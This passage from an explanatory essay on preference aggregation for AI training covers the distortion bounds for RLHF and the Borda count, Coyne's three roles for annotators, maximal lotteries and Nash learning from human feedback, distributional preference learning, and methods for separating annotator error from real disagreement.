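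Random errors can provide some of the missing information. Someone who barely prefers A will sometimes choose B, while someone who strongly prefers A almost never will. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model and chooses *x* over *y* with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^−β(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*))),

where *u* is the person's value for a response, between 0 and 1, and β measures how decisive people are. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method delivers, in the worst case and with unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means that people could get as little as half the average value that was possible.

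If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + *e*^−β) / (1 − *e*^−β)

when there are many possible responses. For the Borda count, they proved an upper limit equal to the square of this number.

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
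| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Distortion grows as people become more decisive, because their answers then say less about how much they care.

An example with β = 5 shows where the loss comes from. Suppose 20 percent of people value one response at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 80 percent value that response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The minority nearly always choose their favourite, while the majority choose against it only 62 percent of the time, so every pair splits almost exactly 50–50. The minority's favourite has an average value of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for any other response, but no method can identify it from the pooled data.

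Asking each person for two comparisons would help distinguish differing values from random answers. If a person's answers are independent given their values, someone given two comparisons that include the minority's favourite would choose it both times 31 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for coin tosses. But standard voting rules such as Borda ignore which answers came from the same person, so they cannot use this information.

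Training a language model can increase the loss, because the penalty for drifting from the starting model may rule out the response that the reward model scores highest. Gölz and colleagues describe a case with three responses, *a*, *b* and *c*, and β = 5. In it, 97.5 percent of people value the responses at 0.2, 0 and 1 respectively, and the other 2.5 percent value *b* at 1 and the other two at 0. Almost all the comparisons involve *c*. Since *b* beats *c* 3.1 percent of the time and *a* beats *c* 3.0 percent of the time, the reward model scores *b* slightly above *a*, although *a* would win 71 percent of direct comparisons with *b*. If the starting model hardly ever produces *c*, training mostly chooses between *a* and *b*, and it favors *b*, whose average value is about an eighth of *a*'s.

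They proved that the distortion of reinforcement learning from human feedback can grow exponentially with β in such cases. If the two responses in each pair are not chosen independently, the distortion has no upper limit that depends only on β. They raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, which shows new and highly ranked models more often than others. These are worst cases, and they did not measure how much value real systems lose.

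### What annotators are for

Whether a minority's answer counts as an error also depends on why the developers asked. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider, providing evidence, and exercising authority on behalf of the public. Evidence can concern either a fact or a community's views, and disagreement is handled differently in each case.

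| Role | What disagreement means | Coyne's example |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Someone has misjudged what the designers want | Whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral |
| Evidence of a fact | Someone is wrong | Whether advice on a medicine's dosage is correct |
| Evidence of a community's views | The community is divided | Whether quoting offensive song lyrics is offensive |
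| Authority | People need a fair way to decide | Whether to take a position on a political controversy |

The earlier results about errors fit the first two rows best, because there is a correct answer. Developers can reasonably check annotators against answers the designers have approved, or combine independent votes. When the question is what a community thinks, a 60–40 split is the answer, and reporting it only as a win for A loses information. When annotators have authority, a majority vote may be a fair way to settle the matter, but it doesn't show that the minority was wrong.

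According to Coyne, developers have used all three approaches, often without saying which. The InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences", and they favoured annotators who agreed with them. Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowd workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. *Jury learning*, a method published by Gordon and colleagues in 2022, lets a developer choose which groups' judgements count and in what proportion.

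One objection is that paid annotators cannot have authority over their employer. Coyne replies that a company could leave them alone, as governments do with the independent agencies they create. But he says the annotators would need to be a random or representative sample of the public, and the company would have to accept their decisions. A company that removes annotators for disagreeing with it cannot claim that the public made the choice. Coyne warns that such claims could shift the blame for harmful outputs from the designers who kept control.

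He recommends separate procedures for separate questions, so that different people can judge medical accuracy and decide how to handle politics. This doesn't settle how to weigh accuracy against the other goals. Coyne accepts this and suggests asking again who should decide.

### Lotteries and plural methods

A system that serves many people can choose responses at random instead of giving everyone the top response in one order. A maximal lottery sets the probabilities so that no other response, or mixture of responses, would be expected to beat it by a majority. In the three-voter cycle, it gives each option a one-third chance.

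Condorcet's sixty voters from the first section give a less even lottery. They preferred *a* to *b* by 6 votes, *b* to *c* by 24, and *c* to *a* by 10. In a three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so *a* gets 60 percent, *b* 25 percent and *c* 15 percent. The most likely order was *b*, *c*, *a*, so *a* comes last in that order but has the highest probability in the lottery. The results differ because the order is found by discarding the narrow win of *a* over *b* as the most likely mistake, while the lottery is calculated as if all three majorities were genuine.

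Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to language models, which already sample their responses at random. The aim is to train a model whose responses would win at least half of comparisons against those of any other model equally close to the starting model. Gölz and colleagues proved that its distortion is the lowest any method can guarantee with one comparison per person. This holds even with the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and regardless of which pairs people compare.

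That guarantee concerns the worst case, and another method may do better in a particular case. In the 60–40 example, the maximal lottery always chooses A, because A beats both other responses. If the majority likes B almost as much as A, as in the first set of values above, the Borda count does much better by choosing B. A lottery also does not match people with the responses they want, so someone who would have preferred *b* may get *a* by chance.

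Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, keeps track of disagreement by giving each response a range of possible scores. In one version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the probability that *a* beats *b* is

Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²)).

A wide range indicates that people, or the criteria they used, disagree about the response.

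The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of label gave the harmful response the higher score for 25.1 percent of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Another version of their method, which ranked responses by the low end of each one's score range, reduced this to 13.4 percent. It judged helpfulness with 66.2 percent accuracy, compared with 68.2 percent for the ordinary model. Ranking by the low end is cautious, which suits safety, but it would also penalise a response that a minority badly needs and most people dislike.

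Developers can also ask people which responses are acceptable instead of which is best. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a Malaysian study, did this with 20 people and 107 prompts. Three people judged each prompt's three responses. For 79 percent of the prompts, at least two people accepted more than one response. One of the paper's examples is the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

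The 79 percent figure is weaker evidence of distinct points of view than it seems. People accepted 65 percent of the responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80 percent of prompts would still have had more than one response with majority support. The written reasons people gave are better evidence, since some reflected different local or cultural perspectives. The study also shows that a forced choice would have hidden how often people found several responses acceptable.

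### When one order is enough

Plural methods add work and complexity, and they are unnecessary for many questions. If everyone prefers one response to another, as with B and C in the 60–40 example, every method discussed here will rank the preferred response higher. Majorities of more than two thirds on every pair also rule out cycles.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a more general result in favour of a single order. If hidden context changes people's values for each response independently and in the same random way, the fitted scores rank the responses by their average value. Slips and passing moods might come close to meeting this condition. It fails when one group consistently values particular responses differently, as with the Pell Grants.

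AI judges also sometimes need only one latent order. In the study by Chawla and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 31B each needed only one for city populations and one for half-lives. A single order can still be wrong, and the researchers suggest that models with little knowledge of half-lives may settle on one uninformative ranking.

A single order is easiest to defend when people accept a standard, such as whether a program runs, and the differences in quality are large. A large majority does not justify a single order by itself. If 80 percent of students would rather skip information about grants, the comparisons give a clear and stable order, but that order is still bad for the other 20 percent. The remedy may be to find out which students need the information, because the best response depends on who is asking.

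### Telling error from disagreement

Pooled comparisons often look the same whether people make errors or disagree, but linking each person's answers can reveal the difference. In the 60–40 example, the same percentages could come from people who all share the order A, B, C but get each comparison involving A wrong 40 percent of the time. If each person compares all three pairs, the two explanations predict very different combinations of answers.

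| One person's answers | Two groups with different orders | One order with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60% | 36% |
| B, C, A | 40% | 16% |
| B, A, C | 0% | 24% |
| A cycle | 0% | 24% |

About a quarter of people contradict themselves if the errors are independent, but nobody does if there are two groups. Collecting this kind of data requires an identifying code for each annotator and some overlap between the pairs that different people judge. Ideally, each annotator also judges a few pairs more than once.

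Consistent answers can still be mistaken. To detect this, developers can include questions with known answers, ask for reasons, or have people judge accuracy and style separately. They can also point out a factual error in the chosen response and ask the person to choose again. Someone who only cared about accuracy should then switch to the correct response, while someone who preferred the first response's style may not.
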